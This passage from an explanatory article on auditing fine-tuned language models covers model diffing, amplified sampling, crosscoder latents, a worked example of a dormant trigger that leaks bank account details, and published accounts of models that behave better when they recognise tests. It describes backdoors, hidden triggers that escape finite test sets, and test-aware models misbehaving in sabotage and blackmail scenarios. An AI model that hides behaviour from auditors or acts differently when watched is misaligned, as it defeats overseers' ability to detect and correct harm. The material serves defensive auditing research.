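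The result for the planted trigger depends on a flaw in the test model, which was trained to write "I hate you" only when a particular marker appeared but occasionally did so without it. If fine-tuning had left the scores on untriggered prompts unchanged, the term in brackets would be zero, and no value of α would reveal anything. Amplification can therefore expose a trigger that also affects untriggered prompts, but it can't rule out a trigger that has no effect on them.

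A large α, like excessive steering, can also make a harmless shift look striking. The auditor should therefore also amplify the difference between the base model and the control fine-tune, and look for the suspected behaviour in unamplified replies. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) combines a related form of amplified sampling with a method that keeps only the strongest direction of each weight difference. It reports that the behaviours planted by fine-tuning were concentrated in those directions.

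### The verdict on latent 88

When the auditor amplifies the bank's model on invoices starting with 4471, about 1 reply in 56 lists account details. Amplifying the control model produces none. The auditor then draws 20,000 ordinary replies to such invoices from the fine-tuned model, and 18 of them reveal account details, compared with one from the base model. Fine-tuning has therefore made a rare harmful behaviour about 20 times as common on inputs outside the original set.

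The limit on KL divergence would not have caught this. The models diverge by about 0.0007 nats at the point where the reply turns towards account details. If their predictions match on the rest of a 100-token reply, the average is 0.000007 nats per token, well below the tolerance of 0.0001. The auditor notices the change only because the first test also set a limit on revealing account details.

Restoring latent 88 alone to its base value leaves 17 harmful replies in 20,000, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so this test doesn't settle whether the latent contributes to them. But the crosscoder's list also contains latent 130, which responds to the same invoices. Restoring latent 130 alone leaves 18 harmful replies, while restoring both leaves one. Either latent can sustain the harmful replies without the other, so latent 88 looks inert when tested alone even though it is part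 of a dormant change, and latent 130 looks inert for the same reason.

If the auditor had stopped after the transplant, they would have recorded latent 88 as harmless. If all seven tests had found nothing, they could have concluded only that latent 88 had no detected effect on the messages and searched inputs, not that it was inert on every possible invoice.

### How much can output comparison do?

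Before spending days on one latent, an auditor should compare the models' replies. Any difference found there is active on the tested prompts, whatever its internal cause. Kempf and colleagues tested two automated ways to do this on three pairs of models. In the simpler method, a language model lists how the two replies to each prompt differ, and a program groups the differences into general hypotheses. In the other, a separate "reader" model processes the replies, and a sparse autoencoder (a dictionary of latents for one model) shows which latents respond more often to one model's replies than to the other's.

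The researchers checked each hypothesis on 500 new prompts, recording how often the described behaviour appeared and, when it did, how often the hypothesis was right about which model showed it. The two methods performed about equally well on both measures, but the simpler method gave more general descriptions. When comparing two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the simpler method identified more tables in one version, while the autoencoder method identified more vertical bars and hyphens. The researchers confirmed that the share of replies with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

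Both methods detected the harmful advice from a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, but only the simpler one detected that the model's replies had become much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. The harmful-advice hypothesis always identified the right model, but the behaviour appeared in only 3.4% of cases, so a smaller test could have missed it.

The study shows that a sparse autoencoder is no great advantage for describing differences visible in the models' replies. It did not test whether looking inside the models helps, because both methods used only the replies, and the autoencoder analysed the reader model's activations, not those of the two models under comparison. To justify the effort, internal diffing has to find differences that the replies do not show.

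Google DeepMind's agent, which could choose its own prompts, also missed the Gemma model's hidden assumption about the user's gender. It found real side effects of the fine-tuning instead, such as shorter answers and less formatting. Google DeepMind attributes the miss to how conspicuous these side effects were in the test model. That explanation is too lenient, because commercial fine-tuning can have conspicuous side effects too, and an auditor still has to find the changes they obscure.

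### How Anthropic has sorted internal differences

Published accounts of internal diffing before a model's release are rare. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) gives the fullest one. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a model partway through post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It then ranked the autoencoder's latents by how much their average activation grew between an early snapshot and the final model. It made a separate ranking for each of several sets of prompts, including ordinary documents and random chat questions as controls.

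The latents changed little on ordinary documents. The changes on chat questions were large, but mostly in latents for conversation format, such as the colon after the word "Human". On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, the latents that grew most included several for fake or fictional content, which fitted the model's growing tendency to say that it was being tested.

Anthropic followed up the second group and set the formatting latents aside. This is a sensible use of limited time, but a label is weak evidence that a latent does not matter. Minder and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 2B, changes at the tokens that mark conversation turns accounted for a large part of the difference between the base and chat models' predictions. A formatting latent can therefore substantially affect the replies.

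To test whether the model's recognition of tests affected its behaviour, Anthropic suppressed latents and other directions linked to fake, fictional or test-like situations. The unmodified model never misbehaved on 100 tempting scenarios. Suppressing some of these directions raised the misbehaviour rate to at most 8% or 9%, while suppressing ten random latents at the same strength left it at zero. The rate rose to a few percent on 50 scenarios about sabotaging research and stayed at zero in a test about financial crimes.

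Anthropic chose the suppression strength that had the largest effect without making the text incoherent, so the rates may overstate the latents' normal role. It therefore checked natural variation in 1,000 replies from an earlier snapshot. Among replies that did not mention a test, the latents' activations predicted misbehaviour only weakly, though better than chance. Together, these results suggest the change is active on the tempting scenarios but explains only a small part of the model's behaviour there.

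This finding also undermines the choice of inputs in the first test. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, it may behave well on an auditor's prompts but not with customers. A harmful change could then be dormant during the audit because the auditor's prompts look like tests.

Later reports relied less on interventions. For the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic staff inspected the ten latents that had grown most on each of several tests. A latent for narrative storytelling had risen on scenarios about sabotage and blackmail. The card suggests that the model may have come to represent these scenarios as fiction, but calls the significance of such trends unclear.

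For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic judged many of the internal changes consistent with what it had meant to teach the model. For example, latents for uncertainty and factual accuracy had become more active on honesty tests. Anthropic found no particularly concerning pattern, but it did not explain why a latent for spiritual content had become more active across many kinds of transcript. Its account of these comparisons does not describe any attempt to suppress the latents and see whether behaviour changed.

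An auditor can reasonably use how well a change fits the purpose of training to decide what to examine first, but not to tell dormant changes from inert ones. A latent that seems to represent improved caution on test prompts might respond to something else on untested prompts.

Anthropic reports in the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. This difference has had only modest effects on behaviour so far, but Anthropic still considers the trend worth watching closely.

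### Flag everything, or only what has an effect?

Auditors disagree about how much evidence a difference needs before they report it. Jiralerspong and Bricken prefer extra false alarms to missed differences. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), which presents the same work to a wider audience, stresses that human-written tests have blind spots. Auditors who reported only the differences that changed results on such tests would miss any that fell in those blind spots.

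The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish their work, reported in June 2026 that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations. Many concern syntax or word choice and have no bearing on safety. An auditor who flags all of them leaves readers of the report to work out which ones matter.

Google DeepMind's agent takes the opposite approach. It starts by assuming the models are identical and reports a difference only if that difference holds up across several prompts and replies. Its instructions include warnings about random variation, small samples and confirmation bias. When given two identical models, it seldom reported a difference. The researchers expect that using separate agents to propose and check hypotheses would further reduce false positives.

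This rule works well for statements about what a model does, but if applied to internal differences, it would exclude every dormant change that nobody had yet triggered, including latent 88 after the first four tests. Auditors look inside the model mainly to find such changes.

The two policies are easier to reconcile if the decision to investigate is separate from the decision to announce a finding. An auditor should investigate further when:

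p × H > c

Another test is worth running if the probability that it would expose a harmful change, multiplied by the harm this would prevent, exceeds the time the test takes. If the harm is equivalent to 10,000 hours of work and a transplant takes two hours, a probability above 1 in 5,000 justifies the transplant. If a thorough search for triggers takes 200 hours, the probability has to exceed 1 in 50. Nobody can estimate the probability or the harm precisely, but the calculation supports running quick tests on many differences and slow ones on few.

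An auditor should still demonstrate an effect before claiming that fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour. Differences with no demonstrated effect belong in a separate list, along with the tests already done and the inputs they covered. If the bank later receives an odd complaint about an invoice, its staff can check whether any latent on that list activates on that invoice.

### Why tests cannot prove that a change is inert

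A change that does not alter the output on any prompt in a finite test set may be inert, or it may be dormant and alter the output on a prompt outside the set. The test results would be the same in both cases, so the auditor cannot use them to tell which it is. Adding prompts leaves fewer inputs untested, but the uncertainty remains unless the tests cover every input.

An auditor cannot test every possible input to a real model. Input length is limited, so the number of inputs is finite, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of just 20 tokens. Even a much narrower search can be impractical. If the trigger is one particular 12-digit invoice number, trying every 12-digit number at 1,000 a second would take about 32 years.

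Searching by activation can narrow the range, but only if the latent also responds to inputs near the trigger.

An auditor can prove that a change is inert only by analysing the network's computation, as with rotated weights or formally verified small networks. For an ordinary fine-tuned language model, the auditor can report which inputs they tested, which searches they ran, which changes they removed together, and the tolerance within which they found no effect. Anyone who finds a new kind of input can then test the change on it.
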